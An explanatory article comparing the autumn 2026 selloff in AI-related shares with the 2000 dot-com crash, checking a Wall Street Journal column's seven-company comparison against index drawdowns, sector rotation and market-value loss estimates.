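# The November 2026 AI stock selloff compared with the dot-com crash of 2000

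## What happened to share prices in 2000 and in autumn 2026?

The dot-com crash was a fall in US share prices, led by technology companies, that lasted from March 2000 to October 2002. It followed a boom in the shares of internet businesses, many of which had little revenue. The 2026 selloff, led by companies that build, supply or sell artificial intelligence (AI), began after the US stock market set a record on 6 October. On 22 November James Mackintosh, a columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, compared the selloff with the first phase of the dot-com crash, from the March 2000 high to the end of that year, and asked whether an AI bubble had already burst. A bubble is, loosely, a set of prices well above what companies' future profits can reasonably justify, though economists dispute how to recognize one.

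### Measuring a fall

A share index combines the prices of many shares into one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, and the Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where many technology companies are listed. Both weight each company by its market value (the share price times the number of shares), so the biggest companies move them most. If a company makes up 8% of an index and its shares drop 10%, the index falls 0.8% even if no other share moves. The older Dow Jones Industrial Average holds only 30 companies and is less weighted toward technology.

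A drawdown is the percentage fall from an earlier high to a later price. The S&P 500 closed at 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026 and at 7,297.07 on 4 December, a drawdown of 6.7% from its closing high, the highest end-of-day price. The index had reached almost 7,845 earlier on 6 October, according to dpa-AFX's German market report *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). Measured from that intraday high, the highest price at any moment of trading, the December drawdown is 7.0%.

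Investors call a fall of at least 10% from a peak a correction and one of at least 20% a bear market. Measured from its October record, the S&P 500 enters a correction at a close of about 7,037 and a bear market at about 6,255. These thresholds are conventions and don't mark any particular change in a company or the economy.

In a rotation, investors sell one group of shares and buy another, so the index falls less than the group they are selling. If technology makes up 40% of an index and falls 5% while everything else rises 2%, the index falls only 0.8%.

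### The dot-com crash, March 2000 to October 2002

The Nasdaq Composite peaked at a close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, and the S&P 500 peaked at 1,527.46 on 24 March. The Nasdaq fell by a quarter in the week ending 14 April. On 1 September the S&P 500 closed at 1,520.77, within half a percent of its record, while the Nasdaq was still 16% below its own.

| | Nasdaq Composite | Drawdown | S&P 500 | Drawdown |
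|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing high, March 2000 | 5,048.62 | – | 1,527.46 | – |
| End of 2000 | 2,470.52 | 51% | 1,320.28 | 14% |
| End of 2001 | 1,950.40 | 61% | 1,148.08 | 25% |
| 9 October 2002 | 1,114.11 | 78% | 776.76 | 49% |

By the end of 2000, the Nasdaq had halved and the S&P 500 had gone through a correction. The S&P 500 first closed 20% below its high on 12 March 2001, almost a year after the peak. In 2001, which included a recession, the S&P 500 lost 13% and the Nasdaq 21%. About half of the S&P 500's total loss in index points came in the last nine months before the October 2002 low.

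Share prices took far longer to recover than to fall, partly because reversing a percentage loss takes a larger percentage gain. An index that has lost 49% must rise by about 97% to return to its old high, and one that has lost 78% must rise by about 350%. The S&P 500 first closed above its March 2000 high in May 2007, then fell back below it in the financial crisis. The Nasdaq did not close above its 2000 high until April 2015. *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the Nasdaq's loss as 77%, but the loss calculated from closing prices is 77.9%.

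Stevenson's article also passes on a short explanation of the boom from the bank Goldman Sachs: plentiful funding and optimism about the internet let companies with little revenue or profit reach enormous valuations, until the market for technology IPOs froze. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

### October 2026

Daily market reports give a reason for nearly every move, usually because a reporter has asked a trader or strategist for one. The reason may well be right, but nobody has tested it before it is published. The link between news and prices is clearest when a single company's shares move right after that company's own news, and much less clear for a whole index, because interest rates, oil prices, elections and profits all affect prices at once.

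| Date in 2026 | Event | S&P 500 close | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record close | 7,818.93 | – |
| 30 October | Intel falls 29% | about 7,580 | about 3% |
| 5 November | Rout after the midterm elections | about 7,350 | about 6% |
| 13 November | Last close before the worst week | 7,561.67 | 3.3% |
| 19 November | Anthropic's stock market debut | 7,175.83 | 8.2% |
| 20 November | S&P 500 enters a correction | 6,910.39 | 11.6% |
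| 27 November | End of the rebound week | 7,298.34 | 6.7% |
| 4 December | Renewed fall | 7,297.07 | 6.7% |

The two rounded closes are estimates. The 5 November close is based on Stevenson's report that the S&P 500 was about 6% below its record after that day's rout. The 30 October close was calculated backwards from there, using the percentage moves that newspapers reported for the rest of that week.

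The Nasdaq Composite also closed at a record, 27,599.79, on the day of the S&P 500's record. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) attributes the rise to strong AI shares and slightly lower Treasury yields (the interest rates on US government debt). Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, had said that demand for computing still exceeded supply, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was worth close to $6 trillion. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) also credits steadier oil prices.

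The Dow, however, was still about 5% below its August peak, and Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, head of global equities at the bank UBS, warned that the rally's gains were coming from fewer shares.

AI shares had already fallen sharply once, around the middle of the year. Chip companies lost more than $1.3 trillion in market value and the Nasdaq dropped over 4% in one session, according to Rosa & Roubini's *Tech sell off signals emerging signs of AI stocks over valuation* (2026). Micron, a memory chip maker whose shares had risen nearly 800% in a year, lost about 13% in a day. South Korea's Kospi index, which is heavily weighted towards two other memory makers, closed 10% lower. At least some chip shares then recovered fully, since AMD set an intraday record on 6 October and Nvidia reached its peak the same day.

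The share price falls at the end of October followed company results, so the reasons given for them are more credible than most. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported slower growth in search advertising, partly because users now put some queries to its "AI mode", and its shares fell 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever. That evening Amazon reported revenue below analysts' estimates and a plunge in free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus what it spends on long-lived assets such as data centers. Intel forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers, and its shares fell 29% on 30 October, also a record. The Nasdaq had its worst day since June that day and finished its worst month in more than a year (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*).

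Lang and Uberti attribute Intel's difficulty to the AI boom, which had sharply raised memory-chip prices and made personal computers harder to sell. On that account, its difficulty came from high AI demand and is weak evidence that demand was fading. The Alphabet and Amazon results fit the worry about AI's returns better, because both companies were spending heavily on AI and got less from it than investors had expected.

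### November 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and in several states candidates who wanted to restrict data centers also won. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.36% and the Nasdaq 5.52%, which put the Nasdaq in a correction. Shares in the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom fell 9% and 10%, and a fund that tracks chipmakers fell more than 12%. As the selling spread overnight, Japan's Nikkei index fell about 6%, and South Korea's Kospi dropped so far that the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI investment fears drive global stock sell-off*.

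Nearly every account said investors feared that the election's winners would slow the construction of data centers. President Trump blamed the voters. The explanation makes sense, and the shares that fell most were the ones that data-center construction supports. The timing fits less well, because shares rose after the election before the fall on 5 November wiped out the gains, according to CNN's reporting in webindia123's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026). Investors may have needed a day to turn from the congressional results to the state ones. Or the previous week's bad earnings may have left many of them ready to sell, and the election prompted them to do it. The price data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

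Share prices then recovered much of the loss. By 12 November the S&P 500 was at 7,592.40, less than 3% below its record, despite falling that day in the first of seven consecutive losing sessions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned the same day and later faced questions from senators about advanced Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. On Friday 13 November the S&P 500 closed at 7,561.67 and the Nasdaq at 25,136.27, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), before heavier losses the following week.

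Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, began trading on 19 November after the largest IPO on record. It had raised $81.34 billion at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.414 trillion, and the shares gained 17% on their first day. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 nevertheless fell 2% to 7,175.83 on worry that the AI boom might be over. More than 90% of the companies in the index lost value that day, which suggests that investors were not simply moving money out of technology and into something else.

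On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% to 6,910.39, taking its decline from its peak past 10%. (An article published within an hour of the close gave 6,918.45, which is probably a preliminary figure.) The Nasdaq fell 5.3% to 22,617.73, which was below its level at the start of the year and 18% below its 6 October close, near a bear market. Over the week the S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the Nasdaq 10%. Nvidia fell about 14% that day and was down more than 40% from its October peak.

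News reports gave many reasons for the selloff. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) linked Nvidia's drop to reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was examining the company's accounting. NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) cited the midterms and doubts about whether AI companies' market values and heavy spending made sense. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) added slower data-center expansion, higher borrowing costs, Huang's exit, and a threat from Trump to tax US companies that build data centers abroad. Anthropic's shares fell 9% on their second day of trading.

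Nobody can say how much of the fall each possible cause explains, because so many occurred on the same day. The reports about Nvidia's accounting best explain Nvidia's own loss, because they were new and specific. They explain less well why Bloom Energy, which sells power equipment, fell 15%, or why Corning, which makes optical products for data centers, fell 11%. A general loss of confidence in AI spending would explain those falls, but that mostly restates the fact that investors were selling.

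Some analysts saw a rotation out of technology shares on 20 November. "Money is leaving tech, not the market," the technology analyst Luke Lango wrote at midday, when the Dow was up and so was a version of the S&P 500 that gives every company equal weight. NPR found that most shares outside technology were rising, and the cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7%. But by the close the Dow was down 1.9%, and Xinhua counted ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors down on the day. Both reports can be true, because a few large companies can pull a sector down while most of its members rise. The rotation was at best partial, and it came one day after almost everything fell.

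Share prices rebounded in the week of Thanksgiving. The S&P 500 rose 5.6% to 7,298.34 and the Nasdaq rose 6.7% to 24,129.50. *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026) reported that it was the market's best week in more than a year. Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive that week, and Anthropic's shares briefly dipped below their IPO price. In Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), traders attributed the rebound mostly to bargain-hunters drawn in by the steep drop in prices and to funds buying back some of the technology stocks they had sold in a hurry. Trading was thin in Friday's half-day session after the holiday. Even after the rebound, both indexes were heading for their worst November since 2008.

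### The position on 4 December 2026

The selling resumed on Friday 4 December. The S&P 500 fell 1.47% to 7,297.07, within two points of its level a week earlier. The Nasdaq fell 2.37% to 24,186.78, 12.4% below its 6 October close. The S&P 500 was no longer 10% below its record, but the Nasdaq still was.

Two pieces of company news explained much of the selloff. Nvidia fell 7.8% after the news site Semafor reported that the company would probably miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), citing other media, reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% short of its internal target for the quarter. OpenAI has no listed shares, but its suppliers and backers do. Shares in SoftBank,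 an early investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo, and Oracle's fell to their lowest price in more than three years.

A jobs report that came out the same morning showed that US employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, when economists had expected a gain. The report was both bad and good for shares, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), because a weaker job market threatens profits but makes further interest-rate increases less urgent.

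Trading was closer to a true rotation than anything in November. An hour before the close, the S&P 500 was down 1.5%, although more of its stocks had risen than fallen. The technology sector ended the day down more than 3.8%, while five of the other ten sectors did not fall.

### The $9 trillion estimate

News outlets also estimated the losses in dollars, and their figures differ considerably. Euronews' *Global stock rout deepens* (2026) reports a record loss of $2.9 trillion for S&P 500 companies on 5 November. The *Financial Times* estimated that day's loss at $3.2 trillion, which is roughly consistent because it covers all US shares. CNN's figure of $2.5 trillion for the whole US market is compatible with Euronews' only if shares outside the S&P 500 rose, but it may date from earlier in the session. International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure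 Risks* (2026) covers only AI shares and dates from 16 November, before the worst of the fall.

The largest figure, a loss of "nearly $9 trillion", appears in the headline of *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026), which the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published on 21 November. The origin of the figure is unclear. The headline and summary refer to global markets and report the sharpest weekly fall in US shares for more than 18 months, but they give no start date or list of countries.

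The S&P 500's losses help narrow down which period the $9 trillion global figure could cover. If S&P 500 companies lost $2.9 trillion in value when the index fell 4.36% on 5 November, they were worth about $66.5 trillion the day before. On that basis, they lost about $5.6 trillion in the week to 20 November and about $7.9 trillion in the whole fall since 6 October. If the $9 trillion was lost in that one week, smaller US companies and every other country accounted for a little over $3 trillion of it. If it was lost over the whole period since 6 October, they accounted for only about $1 trillion.

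The estimate fits the single week better, since Taiwan's index had just had its steepest weekly drop since 1997 and Japanese and South Korean shares had fallen about 5% on the Friday alone. This is an inference from other sources' figures, and the estimate is too poorly documented to be of much use in a comparison with 2000.

A loss of market value is the change in the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares in existence, including the great majority that nobody sold that day. It does not mean that anyone paid out that amount of cash, and it can reverse just as quickly. By the same calculation, S&P 500 companies had regained more than $3 trillion by 4 December.

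## What did Mackintosh compare, and do the figures match?

Mackintosh's column, "Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?", compares the 2026 share-price falls of seven technology companies with the same companies' falls in 2000. The average fall was almost the same in both years, at about half. The indexes match much less closely. The Nasdaq Composite had lost 51% by the end of 2000, but only 18% by 20 November 2026, the last trading day before the column appeared. Much of the difference between the company and index comparisons comes from the choice of companies.

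Only subscribers to the *Journal* can read the whole column, so the details here come from its public excerpt and from press summaries, mainly three that Russian outlets published on 23 November.

### The column's argument

Mackintosh's main evidence is how far each company's shares had fallen from their highest price of the year. Intel had lost 64% in 2026, compared with 60% in 2000, and Oracle had lost 60%, compared with 37%, according to *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026), a summary in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

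He then qualified the comparison himself. In 2026 the selling mostly hit businesses connected with AI, while in 2000 it hit a wide range of companies. The S&P 500 had fallen 12% from its high, less than the "almost 15%" it lost in 2000. That earlier loss was also only the first phase, since another wave of selling followed in 2001, during a recession. (The journalist Shafirko (2026), in *WSJ нашла сходство между падением акций ИИ-компаний и крахом доткомов*, places the recession alongside the fall of 2000. It began in March 2001, so Kommersant has the order right.)

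Mackintosh argued that a speculative bubble in data centers and their equipment was deflating, and that this was one reason for the selloff. He thought the US economy was still holding up but warned that further falls in share prices could damage it. His argument is narrower than his headline, as he did not claim that the whole market had crashed as it did in 2000, or that 2026 had to continue as 2001 did.

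### The seven companies

Life.ru's *Пузырь ИИ лопается?* (2026) lists all seven pairs of figures.

| Company | Main products in 2026 | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors | 60% | 64% | +4 |
| Oracle | Business software, data centers | 37% | 60% | +23 |
| Cisco | Network equipment | 52% | 30% | −22 |
| Micron | Memory chips | 63% | 53% | −10 |
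| Qualcomm | Phone chips | 54% | 42% | −12 |
| Seagate | Hard disks | 37% | 60% | +23 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | 62% | 48% | −14 |
| Average | | 52% | 51% | −1 |

The figures for 2000 agree with historical prices. Intel fell 60%, from its highest close that year of about $74.88 to its last of $30.06. Cisco fell 52%, from about $80.06 to $38.25. For 2026, Nvidia's 48% fall is close to an independent figure. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, found that Nvidia had lost 46% of its market value in seven weeks. A slightly different starting price or end date could explain the two-point gap.

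The average falls in 2000 and 2026 are within about a point of each other, but only because large differences between companies cancel out. The typical company's two falls are 15 points apart. Three of the seven (Intel, Oracle and Seagate) fell further in 2026, and the other four fell further in 2000. The four chipmakers in the table (Intel, Micron, Qualcomm and Nvidia) fell by an average of 60% in 2000 and 52% in 2026, while the other three companies averaged 42% and 50%. The close averages therefore depend on Oracle and Seagate having fallen much further in 2026.

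The companies that fell most also differed between the two years. The correlation between the two columns of falls is about −0.24, on a scale from −1 to +1 where a positive value means that the companies that fell most in one year also tended to fall most in the other. Taken at face value, this means that companies that fell unusually far in 2000 tended to fall slightly less than the others in 2026.

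Seven companies are far too few to support even that statement. Without Seagate the correlation is about −0.05, and without both Seagate and Oracle it is about +0.76, a strong relationship in the opposite direction. The usual 95% confidence interval for seven pairs runs from roughly −0.84 to +0.63, and it assumes a random sample, which this isn't. The averages are also unreliable, because replacing one company could easily move either by several points.

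There's also little reason to expect the same ranking after 26 years, because some of these companies now sell different things. Nvidia made graphics chips for personal computers in 2000. Oracle sold database software then, and by 2026 it was also building data centers for AI companies, including OpenAI. The 60% fall in Oracle's shares in 2026 reflects investors' view of a business that barely existed when the shares fell 37%. Cisco sold the equipment that carried internet traffic during the earlier boom, and its smaller fall in 2026 may just mean it was less central to the AI boom.

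In 2000 the seven fell by an average of 52%, almost the same as the Nasdaq Composite's 51%. In 2026 they fell by an average of 51%, nearly three times the Nasdaq's 18%. They were fairly typical technology shares in 2000 but among the worst hit in 2026, so the table is a reasonable sample of technology shares only for 2000.

Part of that gap comes from the method, which measures each share's fall from its own high. Suppose one share goes from $100 to $50 and stays there, while another rises from $50 to $100 and then returns to $50. Each has fallen 50% from its high. But an investor holding one of each had $150 at the start, $150 in the middle and $100 at the end, a fall of only a third. The average of the separate falls is therefore usually larger than the fall of the group as a whole. But this affects both years, so it can't explain why the seven fell as much as the Nasdaq in one year and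 so much further in the other.

### Companies missing from the table

The table includes only companies whose shares traded in both 2000 and 2026, so it leaves out those that failed or disappeared in between. Pets.com, an online pet shop, went public at $11 a share in February 2000. When it announced that November that it was closing, its shares were worth about 19 cents, 98% less. Many other internet companies ended similarly over the next two years. Because they are missing, the 2000 column understates the crash in technology shares.

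Nobody can correct for this yet in 2026, because nobody knows which of today's companies will fail. A fair comparison would start with lists of technology companies drawn up at each peak and follow every company on both lists.

The table also omits Microsoft, Apple and Amazon, even though all three traded in both years. They lost about 63%, 71% and 80% during 2000, and adding them would raise that year's average loss to at least 58%. They are among the Nasdaq's largest members, so similar losses at all three in 2026 would be hard to reconcile with the index's fall of only 18%. A fuller list of survivors would therefore probably show clearly larger losses in 2000 than in 2026.

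The table also leaves out companies that listed after 2000, including some at the center of the AI boom. CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of AI chips, had lost at least three quarters of its peak value by the time of the column. Including companies like it would make 2026 look worse, but how much worse would depend on which ones were added, since Alphabet and Meta also listed after 2000 and had many sources of income besides AI.

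A group of private investors bought Seagate in November 2000 and took its shares off the market until December 2002. Its 37% fall must therefore end before the other six falls, and the Seagate shares that fell in 2026 date from the later listing. This mismatch is another reason to ignore the correlation, which Seagate's row strongly affects.

### How much each company counts

The table gives all seven companies equal weight, but the S&P 500 weights companies by size, and the sizes of these seven have changed enormously. Nvidia was worth a few billion dollars in 2000 and did not join the index until November 2001, so its 62% fall in 2000 did not lower the index.

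In October 2026 Nvidia was worth close to $6 trillion, or roughly 9% of the S&P 500. A 46% loss on that is about $2.8 trillion. The whole index lost about $7.9 trillion between 6 October and 20 November, according to the earlier estimate from Euronews' figures, so Nvidia accounted for around a third of the fall. Without Nvidia, the rest of the S&P 500 was down about 8%. This calculation is rough, partly because the index counts only publicly available shares, but a somewhat different figure for either total would not change the result much.

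Cisco was the nearest equivalent to Nvidia in 2000. It was briefly the world's most valuable company that March and made up about 4% of the S&P 500. Its 52% fall took about two percentage points off the index, while Nvidia's fall took off about four in 2026. According to Shafirko, Nvidia's losses also pushed it out of the world's three most valuable companies, and Alphabet moved into third.

Such a heavy weight makes the 2026 index unusually sensitive to one company's troubles. Nvidia's shares had dropped more than 25% since the scandal around Jensen Huang began earlier in November, according to NPR. The 48% in the table implies that they were already about 30% below their high before the scandal. The Nasdaq Composite fell by about 11% from 12 November, when Huang resigned, to 20 November, so perhaps half of Nvidia's later loss came with the general decline. The rest is better evidence of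 trouble at Nvidia than of an AI bubble.

### Causes and dates

Intel's row has a similar problem. Its shares fell 29% on 30 October on its forecast for personal-computer sales. Without that day's fall, its total fall would have been 49% rather than 64%. That would have been smaller than its fall in 2000, and only two of the seven companies would have fallen further in 2026 than in 2000.

Removing that day altogether would be too generous. Intel's forecast took about $1 trillion off the value of chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap*, so investors evidently thought it mattered to more than Intel. But the memory chip shortage behind the forecast is a different problem from a collapse in AI demand, and the table does not distinguish between falls caused by each.

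The shares in the table peaked on very different dates. Qualcomm's peaked on the first trading day of January 2000, Cisco's in late March, Micron's in July, and Intel's and Oracle's around the start of September. Micron, Intel and Oracle therefore peaked months after the Nasdaq did. Qualcomm's 54% fall took a year, while Oracle's 37% fall took four months.

The same is true of 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, peaked on 22 June, more than three months before the S&P 500, according to Kadoa's *The AI sell-off compared to well-known stock market crashes* (2026). By 6 November it was 36% below that high, while the S&P 500 was less than 6% below its own. But Nvidia peaked on the same day as the S&P 500. The table therefore combines losses from the autumn selloff with losses that may have begun in the summer.

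### The S&P 500: 12%, 11.6% and "almost 15%"

Two figures for the S&P 500's fall were circulating when the column appeared. Mark (2026), in *The S&P 500 is down 11.6%*, measured from the record close of 6 October, while Mackintosh measured his 12% from that day's intraday high. Both are correct, since the close on 20 November was 11.6% below the closing high and 11.9% below the intraday high.

His "almost 15%" for 2000 is also measured from an intraday high. The S&P 500 reached 1,552.87 during trading on 24 March 2000 and ended the year at 1,320.28, a drop of 15.0%. From the closing high, the drop was 13.6%.

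| Measure | To the end of 2000 | To 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, from intraday high | 15.0% | 11.9% |
| S&P 500, from closing high | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite, from closing high | 51.1% | 18.1% |
| Days since the S&P 500's high | 280 | 45 |

Mackintosh's comparison is consistent because he used an intraday high for both years. Mixing intraday and closing highs can give a misleading result. The gap between the years is 3.1 percentage points with intraday highs and 1.9 with closing highs, but comparing 15% with the 11.6% in circulation gives 3.4, and comparing 13.6% with 12% gives 1.6.

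The individual companies' falls seem to be measured from closing prices, at least for 2000. Qualcomm's shares touched $200 during trading on 3 January 2000 and fell 59% from there. The table has 54%, which matches the fall from the highest close of about $179. Each company's fall in 2000 can still be compared with its fall in 2026, provided that Mackintosh used closing prices in 2026 as well. But the companies' falls in 2000 are not measured in quite the same way as the S&P 500's 15%.

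The end dates matter more than the choice of high. The figure for 2000 stops on the last trading day of the year, a date with no special importance for the crash. Nine days earlier, on 20 December, the S&P 500 had closed at 1,264.74, 17.2% below its closing high. The 2026 figure ends at the worst point of the selloff up to then. If Mackintosh had written two weeks later, he would have compared a fall of 6.7% with the 13.6% fall in 2000.

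The two periods also differ greatly in length, at 45 days in 2026 and 280 in 2000. On 14 April 2000, three weeks after its closing high, the S&P 500 was already 11.2% below that high, close to the 11.6% fall by 20 November 2026. It then recovered nearly all of that loss by September. The 2026 fall therefore resembles the opening weeks of the dot-com crash in spring 2000 rather than the end of that year.

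### The Nasdaq Composite

The Nasdaq's fall is the clearest evidence that the figures don't match closely. To equal its 51% fall in 2000, the index would have had to close at about 13,500 on 20 November 2026, 40% lower than it did.

Extra time doesn't fully explain the difference. By 14 April 2000, the S&P 500 had fallen about as far as it had by 20 November 2026, but the Nasdaq had already dropped 34% in five weeks. Technology shares fell nearly twice as far in 2000 as in 2026 for a similar decline in the broader index.

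The Nasdaq had also lost much more of its earlier gain by the end of 2000. It had more than doubled after the end of March 1999, then fell back to finish 2000 about where it started. In 2026 it rose 33% from its low for the year, on 30 March, to its October record, according to figures in Dow Jones' *NASDAQ Composite Falls 0.39% to 25366.09* (2026). By 20 November it had lost nearly three quarters of that gain but was still 9% above the March low.

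The comparison is similar for the narrower Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's 100 largest nonfinancial companies. It ended November about 13% below its October peak, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). By the end of 2000, it had lost half its value. The EconoTimes figure includes the late-November rebound, so 2026 looks somewhat better than it did when Mackintosh was writing.

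The Nasdaq has changed since 2000, when it contained hundreds of young internet companies with hardly any profits. In 2026 a few very large and profitable companies dominate it, and they would probably fall less even if a bubble in AI equipment had burst. This makes the chip index a better test of Mackintosh's narrower claim.

Chip shares match more closely. The PHLX Semiconductor Index lost about 57% between its high in March 2000 and the end of that year. By 6 November 2026 it had fallen 36% from its June high, and it fell another 10.7% on 20 November alone, by NPR's figures. If it had been flat between those dates, it would have been about 43% below its June high when the column appeared. That is still a smaller loss than in 2000, but the gap is much smaller than for either of the broad indexes.

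### Where the money went

Mackintosh also compared where investors moved their money when they sold technology shares. In 2000 they moved it into utilities and consumer staples (companies that sell everyday goods such as food and soap). In 2026 he found that they were moving it into healthcare. Investors call all three sectors defensive because people keep paying for electricity, food and medicine when the economy is weak.

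The rotation of 2000 was very large. Including dividends, utilities in the S&P 500 returned about 57% that year and consumer staples about 17%, while technology lost about 41%. Healthcare gained about 37%, so it was a refuge then too. The equal-weight S&P 500 returned nearly 10%, so the average large US stock had a good year.

The selling in 2000 hit a wide range of companies within technology and telecommunications, including online shops, software makers, chipmakers and telephone companies. Many shares outside those sectors rose. Life.ru's wording is more exact than Kommersant's because it refers to a wide range of internet companies.

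The rotation limited the S&P 500's losses. Technology made up about a third of the index in March 2000. If that third lost half its value, as the Nasdaq did, it alone would have taken nearly 17 percentage points off the index. The index lost only 13.6%, so the other two thirds must have gained about 5%.

In 2026 the rotation was visible at first but then mostly broke down. Between 6 October and 13 November the Dow rose 1.6% while the Nasdaq fell 8.9%. On 13 November consumer staples gained 1.39% and energy 0.96%, while technology lost 1.7%, according to Xinhua. The Dow then lost 8% in a week. By 20 November it was 6.5% below its 6 October level and, as Lichtenberg reported, in a correction from its record. In 2000 the Dow lost only about 3% in the nine months from the S&P 500's March high to the end of the year.

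A narrower range of businesses lost half their value in the 2026 selloff than in 2000, but the selling was broader among other shares. Both points are compatible with Mackintosh's account, though the second is easy to miss in it. In 2000, a strong rotation from technology into other shares limited the S&P 500's fall. There had been much less rotation by 20 November 2026, and the index had fallen less than in 2000 mainly because technology shares as a whole had fallen much less.

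The change from utilities to healthcare may have happened because data centers use a great deal of electricity, which has made some utility shares partly a bet on AI. On 6 October, when optimism about AI took the S&P 500 to its record, utilities gained 3%, the most of any sector, and healthcare was the only sector to fall, according to Xinhua. One day proves very little, but the pattern is consistent with investors in 2026 no longer being able to avoid AI by buying power companies.

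### The rise and fall of data-center shares

Mackintosh gave two examples of the narrower bubble. Micron's shares nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value. Shares in CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed company that listed in 2025, rose to more than four times their offer price and then fell back to it.

An investor who put $100 into Micron three months before its peak had almost $400 at the peak and still had nearly $190 after the 53% fall. By contrast, an investor who bought CoreWeave at the offer price had made nothing, and one who bought at the top had lost at least 75%.

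CoreWeave's fall also began before the 2026 selloff. The stock had passed four times its $40 offer price by June 2025, and by that December it had lost more than half of its peak value. The fall supports the claim that speculation in data-center companies had gone too far, but it is weaker evidence that a bubble burst in autumn 2026.

The whole group seems to have followed a similar pattern to the two companies. Businesses that supply and build AI infrastructure gained $9.4 trillion in market value over 12 months and had lost about $4.2 trillion (45%) of that gain since June, according to *Financial Times* data that Life.ru repeats. The estimate appears to predate the worst week of the selloff. Here too, most investors who had held from the start were still ahead.

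Borrowed money probably made the swings larger. Shafirko, citing the column, reports that enthusiasm for memory chips was especially strong in South Korea, where private investors were buying shares with loans. Someone who buys $100 of shares with $50 of savings and a $50 loan gains 60% on the savings if the price rises 30%, and loses 60% if it falls 30%. After that loss, the investor has only $20 of the savings left, and the lender may demand more cash or sell the shares. Those sales push the price down further and put other borrowers in the same position.

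Like Mackintosh, some market professionals distinguished between AI equipment and the rest of the market. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told the Associated Press on 20 November that investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could spend without limit. He did not think this had ended the general rise in US share prices that began in October 2022. The fall in chip shares fits his view of AI spending well. It is harder to judge from prices on 20 November whether the general rise had ended, because most of the S&P 500 had fallen the day before and the Dow had just had a very bad week.

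## How often does a first fall of this size become a crash?

Between a quarter and two thirds of past S&P 500 falls of at least 10% have become bear markets, depending on how analysts count separate falls. Crashes as deep as the dot-com crash, which ended in 2002, are much rarer. The index has lost about half its value or more only four times since 1928, including that crash.

### After the first phase

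At the end of 2000 the S&P 500 was 13.6% below its closing high, about the size of an average correction. It then lost another 41% by October 2002. The Nasdaq Composite had already halved, and it lost another 55%. The PHLX Semiconductor Index fell even further, ending up 87% below its record, and took nearly 18 years to recover, according to Kadoa. It had lost about 57% by the end of 2000, so someone who bought chip shares then lost about 70% by the low.

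The dot-com crash included strong rallies. The S&P 500 rose 19% between early April and late May 2001, 21% between September 2001 and January 2002, and 21% again in the summer of 2002. The Nasdaq gained 41% and 45% in the two rallies that began in 2001. None of these rallies returned either index to its level at the end of 2000. The S&P 500's 5.6% gain in Thanksgiving week 2026 was much smaller than these rallies, so it is weak evidence that the selloff had ended.

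If the indexes repeated those later losses from their closes on 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 would fall to about 4,070 and the Nasdaq to about 10,200.

### Krugman's argument about stages

In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) noted on 23 November that AI shares had so far fallen less than technology shares did in the whole dot-com crash. But that crash happened in stages, and he judged the first stage roughly comparable to what AI shares had already been through. On this view, the modest size of the 2026 fall is not reassuring.

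The comparison is fair for AI shares but not for the wider market. The Nasdaq fell 37% from its March 2000 high to 23 May, then rallied that summer. By 20 November 2026, chip shares had fallen about 43%, but the Nasdaq as a whole had fallen only 18%.

Krugman was less confident that AI was a bubble than he had been about housing 20 years earlier. AI is a radically new technology, so he thought historical patterns might not apply to it, though they probably would. He calls AI a bubble mostly because of share valuations, and the stages are a guide to what to expect only if he is right about those valuations.

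Stocks fall 10% on the way to every crash, but also in every correction that stops there. A resemblance between the 2026 fall and the start of the dot-com crash therefore raises the odds of a crash only if the 2026 fall looks less like the start of falls that did not become crashes. A single crash can show that further losses are possible, but estimating how often they follow a first fall of this size also requires data on the falls that went no further.

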